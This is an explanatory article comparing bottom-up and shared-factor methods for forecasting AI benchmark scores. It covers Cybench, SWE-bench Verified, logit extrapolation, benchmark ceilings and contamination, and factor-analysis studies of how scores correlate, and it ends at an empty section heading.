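# Forecasting AI capability progress: one benchmark at a time or from a shared factor

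## What are the two ways to forecast AI capability?

AI capability forecasters try to predict how well AI systems will perform in the future. Most numerical forecasts are of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. A benchmark might contain 40 hacking puzzles, for example, and the score would be the percentage that a model solves. Forecasters have two main ways of predicting such a score. In a bottom-up forecast, they treat each benchmark separately and work from its own history and details. In a common-factor forecast, they first predict one quantity that many benchmarks share, such as the computing power used in training or a general index of capability, and then derive each benchmark's score from it.

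Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked people, in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, to predict the best score any AI system would reach by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark. They told respondents that the best score so far was 35%. A bottom-up forecaster answering this question would plot Cybench's past scores, extend the curve by a year, and consider how hard the remaining tasks are. The curve would cover only a few months, because Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) had introduced the benchmark, in *Cybench*, in August 2024.

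A common-factor forecaster first predicts how capable the best models will be in general, then estimates what they would score on Cybench. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) did this using Chatbot Arena, a website where users see two models' answers to the same request and vote for the better one. The votes give each model a rating like a chess player's. The researchers extended the trend in the best models' ratings to January 2026 and estimated the Cybench score that goes with such a rating. They forecast 55% for models with a simple set of tools and 66% for models with the best tools available. The median forecast in the survey was 62%, and the best score at the end of 2025 was 82%.

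### Frontier, elicitation, saturation and logit

The 35% in the survey question was meant to be the frontier, the best score (or best model) available at a given date. Pimpale and colleagues count a model as on the frontier if no earlier model scored higher. The frontier is easy to get wrong. Binksmith and colleagues learned afterwards that the US AI Safety Institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1 model on Cybench, so their respondents started from a figure ten points too low.

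A score also depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into tools, prompts and extra computation to get a model's best result. With a simple set of tools, Pimpale and colleagues got Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to solve about 33% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The best public system running on the same model solved 62.2%. Part of any rise in the frontier therefore comes from people getting more out of existing models.

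A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Cybench saturated within two years. According to the newsletter kenhuangus, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all 35 of the Cybench tasks that the company ran, in every trial, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer informative enough about frontier models. Tests meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months, according to Stanford University's yearly AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026).

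A benchmark's ceiling can be below 100%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of that benchmark's 500 problems, the ones that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. Reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark), mostly tests that reject correct solutions. If nobody could pass the tests for those problems without inside knowledge, the ceiling would be about 84%. The research organisation Epoch AI cites lower estimates of the error rate, between 5 and 10%. With any of these error rates, the 95.5% that R&D World (2026) lists for Claude Mythos 5 is a doubtful measure of programming skill. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory, and it has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

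Scores flatten out near the bottom and top of the scale, so forecasters usually convert them to logits. The logit of a score $p$ is the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. The logit is 0 for a score of 50%, 1 for 73%, 2.2 for 90% and 3.2 for 96%, so a rise from 90% to 96% counts as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. On this scale an S-shaped curve becomes a straight line, which is easy to extend. The median forecast for Cybench was a rise of 1.1 logits in a year, from −0.62 to 0.49. The gap between the weak and strong set-ups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified was 1.2 logits. Better tools for an unchanged model therefore made slightly more difference on SWE-bench Verified than forecasters expected from a year of progress on Cybench.

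### The equation that both approaches share

For a model $m$ and a benchmark $b$, the two approaches share the equation

$$\text{logit}(p_{m,b}) = \lambda_b F_m + u_{m,b}$$

The logit of the score equals the loading $\lambda_b$ times the shared factor $F_m$, plus a task-specific part $u_{m,b}$. The shared factor is a single number for the model's general capability. The loading is how strongly scores on this benchmark respond to the shared factor. The task-specific part includes how hard the benchmark is for all models and whatever makes this model better or worse at it than its general capability would suggest.

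The same rise in the shared factor can raise scores by different amounts on different benchmarks. Suppose the best model scores 50% on two benchmarks and the shared factor then rises by 0.5. On a benchmark with a loading of 2, the logit rises by 1 and the score goes to 73%. On a benchmark with a loading of 1, the logit rises by 0.5 and the score goes to 62%.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write the equation as

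$$\text{score} = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b))$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a logit back into a score, $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ is a slope. They compare this with chess, where puzzles as well as players can have ratings. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Taking logits of both sides gives $\alpha_b C_m - \alpha_b D_b$, so the slope is the loading, and $-\alpha_b D_b$ is the portion of the task-specific part that is the same for every model. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, use nearly the same relation, but they apply it to error rates and let capability be several numbers instead of one.

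The single-number version has no term for a model's particular strengths, so they appear as prediction errors. On SWE-bench Verified, the equation Ho and colleagues fitted gave too high a score for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for image tasks.

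A bottom-up forecaster focuses mainly on $u$. They ask what the tasks are like, how many have faulty answers, and whether AI companies are training for this test. They do not model $F$, so general progress enters their forecast only through the benchmark's own past scores. A common-factor forecaster focuses mainly on $F$, which they can estimate from many benchmarks and a long series of models. They then fit a loading and a fixed difficulty for the benchmark they want to forecast, and usually assume that the rest of $u$ is zero.

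The mathematics of the two can be almost identical. In one of the direct methods that Pimpale and colleagues tested, the logit of the best score is a straight line in the release date $x$, so that $\text{logit}(y) = ax + b$. In their two-step method, the general rating $z$ is a straight line in the date, $z = cx + d$, and the logit of the score is a straight line in the rating, $\text{logit}(y) = ez + f$. Putting the rating into the last equation gives

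$$\text{logit}(y) = ecx + (ed + f)$$

which is again a straight line in the date. What differs is the data behind the slope. In the direct method, $a$ comes only from the record-setting scores on that one benchmark, and at the end of 2024 Cybench had few of those. In the two-step method, $c$ comes from the ratings of frontier models and $e$ from every model that has taken the benchmark, weak ones included. That is a good deal more evidence. The price is that $e$ and $f$ stay fixed, so if companies start to train hard on hacking tasks, the two-step forecast will come out too low.

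A forecaster can get the shared factor from any of three sources:

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that developers use to train a model, and Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of similar models general capability rises in a straight line with its logarithm.
- A capability index is a single number per model that researchers estimate from many benchmarks, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI computes from 41 of them.
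- Correlations between scores can also supply the factor, since a forecaster can take a table of models and benchmarks and compute the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, known as the first principal component.

To predict benchmark scores from an index value, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve for each benchmark in its index, using the models that have both an index value and a score on that benchmark. The height of the curve at a given index value is the expected score.

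### Five benchmarks that recur

Binksmith and colleagues based the first part of their survey on five benchmarks that appear repeatedly in the forecasting literature.

- RE-Bench, from the AI evaluation organisation METR, has seven open-ended machine-learning problems, such as speeding up code for a graphics chip. A score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches a human expert's solution.
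- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bug reports and feature requests from Python projects on GitHub, the code-sharing site. The model writes a code change without seeing the tests, and all the tests must pass.
- Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional-level "capture the flag" competitions, in which the model must find a weakness in a system and exploit it to retrieve a secret string.
- OSWorld has 369 everyday computer tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or duplicating slides, which the model carries out in a real operating system.
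- FrontierMath has several hundred original and extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

These benchmarks differ a lot in how they relate to human ability. Zhang and colleagues rate each Cybench task by the time the fastest human team took in competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In their first tests, without hints, AI agents solved only tasks that had taken human teams 11 minutes or less. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead reports the share of tasks that people completed, which was 72.36%, compared with 12.24% for the best model. By June 2026, R&D World listed 85.0% for Claude Mythos 5 on a version called OSWorld-Verified. The two model scores are not strictly comparable because, according to Epoch AI, an update in July 2025 changed most of OSWorld's tasks.

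SWE-bench Verified is a cleaned-up subset of *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023), which has 2,294 problems. When the original benchmark was published, the best model solved 1.96% of them. Some of the failures were due to flaws in the benchmark, and OpenAI later had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems and kept 500.

RE-Bench needs an adjustment before the shared equation applies to it, because a model can score above 1 and the benchmark has no natural maximum. Pimpale and colleagues set the ceiling at 1.67, Epoch AI gets 1.82 by averaging the estimated maximum for each task, and Binksmith and colleagues put it at around 2.0. The expert's score of 1 is therefore 60%, 55% or 50% of the ceiling, respectively. The choice of ceiling affects a forecast because an S-shaped curve starts to slow down at its halfway point.

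### Methods, not camps

Many forecasters mix the two approaches. Epoch AI reviewed the written reasons that some of the survey's respondents gave. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that the tasks suit reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Others pointed out that many companies tune their models for this benchmark. Both arguments are bottom-up. A third group argued that benchmark scores in general rise quickly through the steep part of the S-curve once they start to climb, so they forecast scores of around 90%, close to where they expected saturation. On Cybench, many respondents thought that companies would avoid reporting high scores for fear of scrutiny, which a capability index does not account for.

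Benchmark forecasts also varied with respondents' general views about AI. Those who expected machines to beat human workers at every task before 2030 tended to give higher forecasts than those who expected it later. Epoch AI notes that the two expectations need not go together, since a person could expect benchmark scores to rise quickly and still doubt that they mean much for progress towards such machines.

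Details of the task also affect common-factor forecasts. For January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified of 54% with weak elicitation and 87% with strong elicitation, while their forecasts for Cybench were much closer, at 55% and 66%. They think this is probably because far fewer people had tried to get good scores on Cybench. If so, the 66% reflected how little effort had gone into the benchmark, and that effort could grow quickly without any change in general capability.

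## How is a single benchmark extrapolated?

To extrapolate a single benchmark, a forecaster transforms its record scores, fits a straight line to them over time, extends the line to a future date and converts the result back into a score. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* uses this method to forecast scores on benchmarks in software, mathematics and biology.

1. Collect scores that testers obtained under comparable conditions. Binksmith and colleagues, for example, accepted only scores from a single attempt at each SWE-bench Verified problem. They left out the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for its o3 model before release, because o3 had five attempts at each problem.
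2. Keep only the frontier scores (the running best).
3. Rescale the scores so that 0 is what guessing would earn and 1 is the ceiling. On a four-option multiple-choice test guessing earns 25%, so a score of 50% becomes 0.33.
4. Convert to logits. The logit of exactly 0 or 1 is infinite, so the researchers behind *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026), who predict missing benchmark scores, first move such scores slightly inwards.
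5. Fit a straight line to the logits against the models' release dates.
6. Extend the line to the date of interest, then undo the logit and the rescaling.
7. Attach an interval. Epoch AI gives a 90% prediction interval, which it calculates from the scatter of past scores around the curve and the uncertainty in the fitted parameters. It warns that the full uncertainty is larger.

For a score $p$ at date $t$, with guessing score $g$ and ceiling $L$, the fitted line is

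$$\text{logit}\left(\frac{p-g}{L-g}\right) = a + bt$$

where $b$ is the rise in logits per year. Epoch AI skips the logits and fits the S-curve to the rescaled scores directly. The family of curves is the same but the weighting differs. On the logit scale, an error of one percentage point at a score of 3% counts about nine times as much as the same error at 50%.

### A worked example

Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 20% to 50% in a year, guessing scores 0%, and the ceiling is 100%. The logits of the two scores are −1.39 and 0, so the line through them rises by 1.39 a year. Extending it another year gives a logit of 1.39, or a score of 80%. The odds of solving a task lead to the same forecast. They quadruple from 1:4 to 1:1 in the first year, so they should reach 4:1 after another year.

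Now suppose that faulty questions cap the benchmark at 90%. The forecaster divides each score by 0.9 before taking logits. The 20% becomes 22.2%, with a logit of −1.25, and the 50% becomes 55.6%, with a logit of 0.22. After another year the logit is 1.70, which is 84.5% of the ceiling, or a score of about 76%. Lower ceilings reduce the forecast further, and the gap widens with time:

| Ceiling | Forecast one year later | Forecast two years later |
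|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 94% |
| 95% | 78% | 90% |
| 90% | 76% | 86% |
| 84% | 73% | 81% |

Epoch AI did not expect the ceiling to affect its fits much, because most of its data points were well below it. That is reasonable for the part of the curve with data, but less safe for forecasting when a benchmark will reach 90%, because with some of these ceilings the curve never gets that high.

The shape of the curve matters about as much. A Gompertz curve is a lopsided S that starts to slow down at 37% of its ceiling, rather than at 50% like the logistic curve, which logits turn into a straight line. A Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100% that passes through the same scores of 20% and 50% gives 74% after another year.

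Past scores are often not enough to determine which shape is right. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted a logistic curve, a Gompertz curve and a straight line to the running best score on five older benchmarks, each with only 7 to 10 record scores. The logistic fitted best on two benchmarks, the Gompertz on one and the straight line on two. The logistic and the Gompertz scored almost the same on the statistical criterion for all five. Krakauer also estimated the ceilings from the data, getting 94% for MMLU (a general-knowledge exam), 92% for GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and an impossible 104% for HumanEval (short programming tasks).

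A line fitted to two data points passes through both, leaving no scatter from which to calculate an interval. A forecaster can still allow for chance in the scores. If the benchmark has 100 questions and chance affects each answer independently, the 90% interval around the forecast of 80% runs from about 65% to 90%. An interval that also covered other sources of error would be wider.

### Why forecasts fail near the bottom of the curve

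Luck on a few questions can change a forecast substantially when scores are low. Scores of 2% and then 5% a year later give a forecast of 12% for the following year. On a benchmark with 100 questions, a change of one question in each score could make them 3% and 4%, which would give a forecast of 5%, or 1% and 6%, which would give 29%. Two years ahead, the forecasts would be 7% and 72%. In the worked example, changing each score by one question moves the one-year forecast only between 78% and 82%.

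Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain why S-curves in general are hard to forecast from early data. A logistic curve obeys the equation

$$y' = k\left(1 - \frac{y}{L}\right)y$$

where $k$ is the growth rate and $L$ the ceiling. While $y$ is small the bracket is close to 1, so growth is close to exponential whatever the ceiling is. Early data therefore give a good estimate of $k$ and very little information about $L$ or the date of the midpoint. The problem can be worse than noise. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of S-curves that are exactly exponential up to half their ceiling, so that even perfect data from the lower half would not reveal where growth ends.

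Fitted S-curves tend to put the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level. Sandberg and colleagues recommend treating both estimates as lower bounds. They trace repeated false predictions of peak oil production, and of the end of the COVID-19 pandemic, to S-curve fits and similar methods. This tendency is a reason for caution about *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fits an S-curve to METR's data on the length of tasks that models complete and puts the midpoint in the past.

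Benchmarks are easier to extrapolate than oil because the forecaster knows the ceiling to within the error rate of the questions. A rule of thumb from epidemic modelling holds that predictions become reliable once a curve has passed a third of its ceiling, though Sandberg and colleagues would consider trusting it only where independent evidence fixes the ceiling. For most benchmarks, that means waiting for a score of about 30%. Scores can jump before then. The best score on FrontierMath was 2% when Binksmith and colleagues opened their survey. OpenAI announced o3 before the survey closed, and Binksmith and colleagues put its score at 24%, their best guess after allowing for the cost of running it. The score rose by 2.7 logits in a few weeks, which would take two years at the rate in the worked example.

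### Details that only a bottom-up forecaster uses

Someone who knows a benchmark well can adjust the trend line for things that a general capability index leaves out, such as faulty questions and contamination. Contamination means that models have seen the questions or answers in training, which makes the line steeper without any gain in skill.

Changes in elicitation can also distort the trend line. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, Brand and Denain (2025) measured a score of 33% for a version of DeepSeek's R1 model using their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% using different ones, a gap of about one logit. A forecaster who combines both kinds of score in one series will mistake changes in tools for changes in models.

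Scores also depend on the test budget. At the end of 2024, the best score on RE-Bench was 0.61, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet achieved with the best of 128 half-hour attempts at each task, at a cost of about $1,300. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.60 with 16 two-hour attempts, for about $600. Any forecast for RE-Bench therefore includes a guess about how many attempts future testers will pay for.

A benchmark score can depend heavily on how refusals are counted. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which declines some science questions for safety reasons. On GPQA Diamond, the testing company Vals AI measured a score of 93.18% when it passed the refused questions to another Claude model and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures.

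Companies also decide which benchmarks to train for and which results to publish. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic often lists SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a model, and some people's job is to raise scores on it. Other benchmarks get less attention. Epoch AI gives 1.13 as the best RE-Bench score of 2025. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got that score on five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten it if anyone had tested them. The running best includes only published scores, so it can lag behind what models can do.

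### The case of SWE-bench Verified

Estimates of SWE-bench Verified's error rate range from about 6% to about 16%. Brand and Denain identified 85 of its 500 problems that none of the five best submissions on the public leaderboard had solved. They checked 40 of these by hand and judged 14 to be invalid, which implies that about 6% of the whole benchmark is faulty, or 10% if problems that only one or two of the submissions solved are faulty equally often. OpenAI's audit put the figure at about 16%. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses a different name fails. In another, the tests check fixes for three separate bugs, but the description covers only one.

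These estimates imply a ceiling between 84% and about 95%. At the end of 2025 the best score was 80.9%, but the models Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems. Since 87% is above the lower estimate, some of the problems that OpenAI's reviewers called faulty must have been solvable, whether by a lucky choice of name or from memory.

In February 2026 OpenAI observed that progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. A straight line in logits through those two scores gives 86% after another six months, and assuming a ceiling of 84% lowers the forecast to 83%. By 1 September, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% and six other models at 95% or more. The rise in logits was nearly six times what the line predicted. Vals AI gives all these models the same minimal set-up, with a command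 line as the only tool, so elaborate tools do not explain the larger rise.

Part of the explanation is that the models got better at the harder problems. Vals AI groups the problems by how long a fix would take an engineer. Claude Opus 4.5, which OpenAI checked for contamination, solved 75% of the problems that take 15 minutes to an hour and 40% of those that take one to four hours. Claude Opus 5 solved 97% and 90%. Many of the earlier failures therefore had little to do with faulty tests, and a forecaster who blamed the slowdown on the ceiling would have been wrong.

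Contamination probably explains some of the rest. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter named `edit_only` that the description does not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. Faulty tests therefore limit scores only for models that have not seen the answers. The size of each effect is unknown because a total score includes both fixes that a model worked out and fixes that it remembered.

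The tests can also be too lenient. Brand and Denain point out that a change can pass them and still introduce new bugs. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares the automatic grader's verdicts on pull requests (PRs), which are proposed code changes, with the judgement of project maintainers. METR found suggestive evidence that models are improving more slowly by the maintainers' standard than by the grader's. A forecaster who predicts the SWE-bench Verified score correctly can therefore still overestimate how quickly usable code is improving.

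Vals AI has now archived the benchmark as saturated. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed".

### Strengths and weaknesses

The best argument for extrapolating a single benchmark is that the data measure what the forecaster wants to predict. The record scores reflect more computing power, better training methods, better tools and deliberate training for the test. The forecaster does not need to know how much each contributed, as long as their combined effect continues. If companies begin to train hard for a benchmark, its curve steepens as soon as the new scores appear.

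There is also good reason to expect an S-curve, because improving models solve the few easiest tasks first, then the bulk of the benchmark, then the few hardest. Ho and colleagues note that scores generally follow a roughly S-shaped path over time, and in their model the slope depends on how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI points out that this simple S-curve fit has been used as a baseline before, particularly once scores have reached the middle of the range.

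The best score does not stay in the middle of the range for long. At the slope in the worked example, it goes from 20% to 80% in two years, so a forecaster who waits for enough mid-range scores to measure the slope has perhaps a year left to forecast. SWE-bench Verified was useful only from August 2024 to September 2026.

Testing methods can also change partway through these short histories. According to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch AI made a major upgrade to its tools, test environments and token limits (caps on how much text a model may read and write) in February 2026. When it retested the key models, their scores rose significantly, and its default chart now leaves out earlier results. The set of problems has also varied. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500, OpenAI used 477 for GPT-5, and Anthropic used 489 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These differences have a small effect, since failing all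 16 problems that Epoch AI excludes would lower a perfect score by only 3.2 points. The change in tools and limits was a larger problem, because fitting a line across it would make gains from better testing look like faster progress.

A bottom-up forecaster also has no trend to extrapolate when a benchmark does not yet exist or every model still scores zero on it. Epoch AI acknowledges this limit in *AI in 2030*, writing that prediction requires existing progress on a relevant benchmark. Its software example was a large open-ended project, such as building a new database from a general description, which arguably no benchmark of the time covered thoroughly. For such a task, a forecaster could use the slope of an older benchmark and guess a starting score. This would assume that progress on different benchmarks has something in common, which is the premise of a common-factor forecast.

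## How strongly do benchmark scores move together?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In the main studies, the correlation between two benchmarks averages between 0.56 and 0.73, and a single shared factor often accounts for two-thirds to three-quarters of the variation in scores. This supports the premise of shared-factor forecasts. But the figures depend heavily on which models and benchmarks researchers include, and they describe differences between models rather than errors in forecasts.

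### A toy example

Suppose four models take three benchmarks.

| Model | Coding | Maths | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 60% |
| C | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| D | 90% | 60% | 80% |

A correlation measures how closely two columns rise and fall together, from −1 to 1. The coding scores differ from their average by −20, −20, 0 and 40 points, and the maths scores differ from theirs by −30, −20, 30 and 20. Multiplying each model's two differences and adding the products gives 1,800. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares, 2,400 and 2,600, gives a correlation of 0.72. Coding and images also correlate at 0.72, and maths and images at 0.62. A rank correlation applies the same calculation to the models' positions (first, second and so on) instead of their scores, so it is unaffected when scores bunch up near a ceiling.

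Principal component analysis compresses the table into one number per model. The analyst first rescales each column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, then finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models, called the first principal component. Here the weights are 0.60 for coding and 0.57 for each of the others, and the scores are −1.8 for A, −0.6 for B, 0.6 for C and 1.8 for D. Their variance is 2.37, so the first principal component explains 79% of the three columns' total variance of 3.

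Factor analysis starts from the equation that both forecasting approaches share, here applied to the rescaled percentages instead of logits. If the task-specific parts are unrelated to the shared factor and to each other, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings, so the three correlations are enough to solve for all three loadings. The squared loading for coding is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.62, or 0.84, and the other two are 0.62. The factor explains the average of the three, 69%. This is lower than the 79% from principal component analysis because that method treats all variation as common, as Kearns (2025) points out in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. That includes variation from quirks such as the wording of one benchmark's instructions.

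A component that explains 79% of the variance can still be far off on individual scores. The unexplained 21% corresponds to a typical error of 46% of the standard deviation (the square root of 0.21), or about 12 percentage points in the toy table. For model C in maths, the component implies a score of 50%, but the model got 70%.

The first component would also explain 33% of the variance in three unrelated benchmarks, and more by chance in a small sample. Analysts therefore often run a parallel analysis, which keeps only the factors that are stronger than those in random tables of the same size. A factor that passes this test may still not be a single underlying ability. It could reflect model size, release date or anything else that makes some models better across the benchmarks.

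### The main measurements

Epoch AI ranked models on the benchmarks in its public collection, keeping only benchmarks that had at least five models in common with each of the others. That left 15 or 17 benchmarks (its write-up gives both numbers), and the median rank correlation between pairs was 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category (maths, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so a maths score predicts a coding score nearly as well as it predicts another maths score. Some of these correlations rest on very few models. With five models, two unrelated benchmarks would show a rank correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

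Larger samples come from Hugging Face, a website where developers share open models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, took 3,862 models from there and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They compared 12 tests, mostly assembled from sections of MMLU. All the correlations were positive, from 0.35 to 0.99. They had expected four groups of abilities, based on a theory of human intelligence, but that structure did not work, and a single factor fitted poorly. The structure that did fit had a strong general factor, a weaker one for knowledge and reading, and three extra links between pairs of very similar tests. The general factor explained 66% of the variance, compared with 40 to 50% in human intelligence tests.

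*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors instead of one: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. According to Kearns's summary, the analysis covered 29 models and 34 tasks. The factors overlap, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and 0.43 with language modelling. Comprehension also correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of the number of parameters, the adjustable values in a model and the usual measure of its size. With so few models, the factors' fit to the data fell short of the usual standard in social science.

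Kearns studied 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and reasoning problems. The average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64. Two tasks that involve looking up details in a list correlated at 0.93, while a task on judging statements about sport and one on working out who is lying correlated at only 0.11.

In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) report the highest share of variance explained by one factor, 75%, across 156 models and 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. They also gave ten models tests adapted from neuropsychology. Scores on one of these, a picture-based pattern puzzle, had almost no correlation (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. Ten models is a small sample, but the result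 suggests that the strength of the general factor partly reflects which tests people usually run.

| Study | Models | Tests | Average correlation | Share of largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 5 or more per pair | 15 or 17 | 0.73 (ranks) | – |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 0.73 | 66% of all variance |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 34 | 0.56 | 33% of shared variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 0.64 (ranks) | 72% of shared variance |
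| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | – | 75% of all variance |

### Why the figures differ

Two of the percentages in the last column are shares of all the variance in scores, and the other two are shares of only the variance that the factors jointly explain. That second total is smaller, so the gap between the 72% and the 75% would be more than three points if both were shares of the same total.

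The number of factors also depends on the scale used for the scores. Kearns found one dominant factor in raw percentages. After converting the scores to logits, with an adjustment for guessing, the three largest factors explained 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns argues that the dominant factor was largely a proxy for model size. But the logit scores split into several factors whether or not the analysis included size, so the change of scale seems to be the main reason for the split. Forecasters who extrapolate logits should therefore be wary of relying on a share of variance calculated from percentages.

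Similar tests inflate the correlations. Three of Ilić and Gignac's tests were mixtures of MMLU's knowledge questions, and these correlated with each other at 0.98 to 0.99. Ilić and Gignac acknowledge that their general factor may look stronger than it would with a more varied set of tests, such as one that included spatial puzzles. Short tests lower the correlations, because luck on individual questions adds noise to the scores. Among the six tests with 52 or fewer questions, the average correlation was 0.63.

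The range of models included probably has the largest effect on these correlations. In the toy table, model A scores poorly on everything, and removing it lowers the correlation between maths and images from 0.62 to exactly 0. If A were three years older than the others, all of that correlation would come from progress over time rather than from differences between current models.

Real data have the same problem. Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, which raises correlations between benchmarks that cover long periods. METR's time-horizon data run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Fiction.liveBench, in the same collection, covers only models released since December 2024, and its correlations could be lower for that reason alone. Differences in model size also raise correlations. When Kearns removed the part of each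 score that model size predicts, the average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

Whether to include old models depends on the forecast. They are useful for predicting the frontier three years ahead, because they help to show how benchmarks respond to general progress. But someone predicting which of two rival models will score higher next month should ignore them, because they make the benchmarks look more interchangeable than they are.

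### Six possible structures

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough test of whether one factor is enough. It uses 4,287 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models on six benchmarks until March 2025. The benchmarks were IFEval (following precise instructions), BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of MATH (school mathematics problems), GPQA, MuSR (reasoning about stories such as murder mysteries) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

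Hardy and colleagues analysed individual right and wrong answers instead of total scores. The benchmarks contain more than 20,000 questions in total, too many to fit at once. They therefore drew a small random sample of questions from each benchmark, fitted six alternative structures to the sampled questions, and repeated this 400 times.

In the table below, fit runs from 0 (no better than assuming that all answers are unrelated) to 1, and 0.95 is the usual standard. The third column gives the fit after Hardy and colleagues shuffled the labels showing which benchmark each question came from. Prediction is the probability that the structure gives a right answer a higher probability than a wrong one, on data not used for fitting, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

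| Structure | Fit | Fit with shuffled labels | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated ability for each benchmark | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| A general factor that acts through benchmark abilities | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Separate but correlated benchmark abilities | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| A general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
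| A general factor plus correlated benchmark factors | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The first structure treats each benchmark as a separate skill, as a leaderboard does. It fits badly because it rules out any correlation between benchmarks. It still predicts a model's answers well, because the model's other answers on the same benchmark are a good guide. The two structures with correlated benchmark factors are flexible enough to match the data they were fitted to but predict new data poorly.

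Hardy and colleagues prefer a model with one general factor plus unrelated benchmark factors, which fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all the repetitions. A model with only the general factor comes fairly close, though, with a prediction score of 0.90 against 0.95. Adding benchmark factors raises the fit from 0.76 to 0.84, but adding them with meaningless labels already raises it to 0.80, so nearly half of the gain comes from having a more flexible model rather than from the benchmarks themselves.

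The benchmark factors are also hard to measure once the general factor is removed. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliability was 0.85 for the general factor, 0.68 for the instruction-following factor, 0.62 for the mathematics factor, and between 0.25 and 0.29 for the other four. The small samples of questions lower these figures, so those four benchmarks may still measure something distinctive. Instruction-following seems to depend mostly on how developers tune a model. Models tuned to follow instructions in a chat format scored much higher on the instruction-following factor and possibly lower on the MuSR factor.

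None of the six structures reached the usual standard of fit, although that standard comes from studies with far fewer subjects. All of them underestimated how strongly questions from different benchmarks correlate. The general factor may also be too large, because this kind of analysis tends to overstate general factors in human data, and nobody has checked whether it does so for AI models.

### How steadily does the general factor rise with size?

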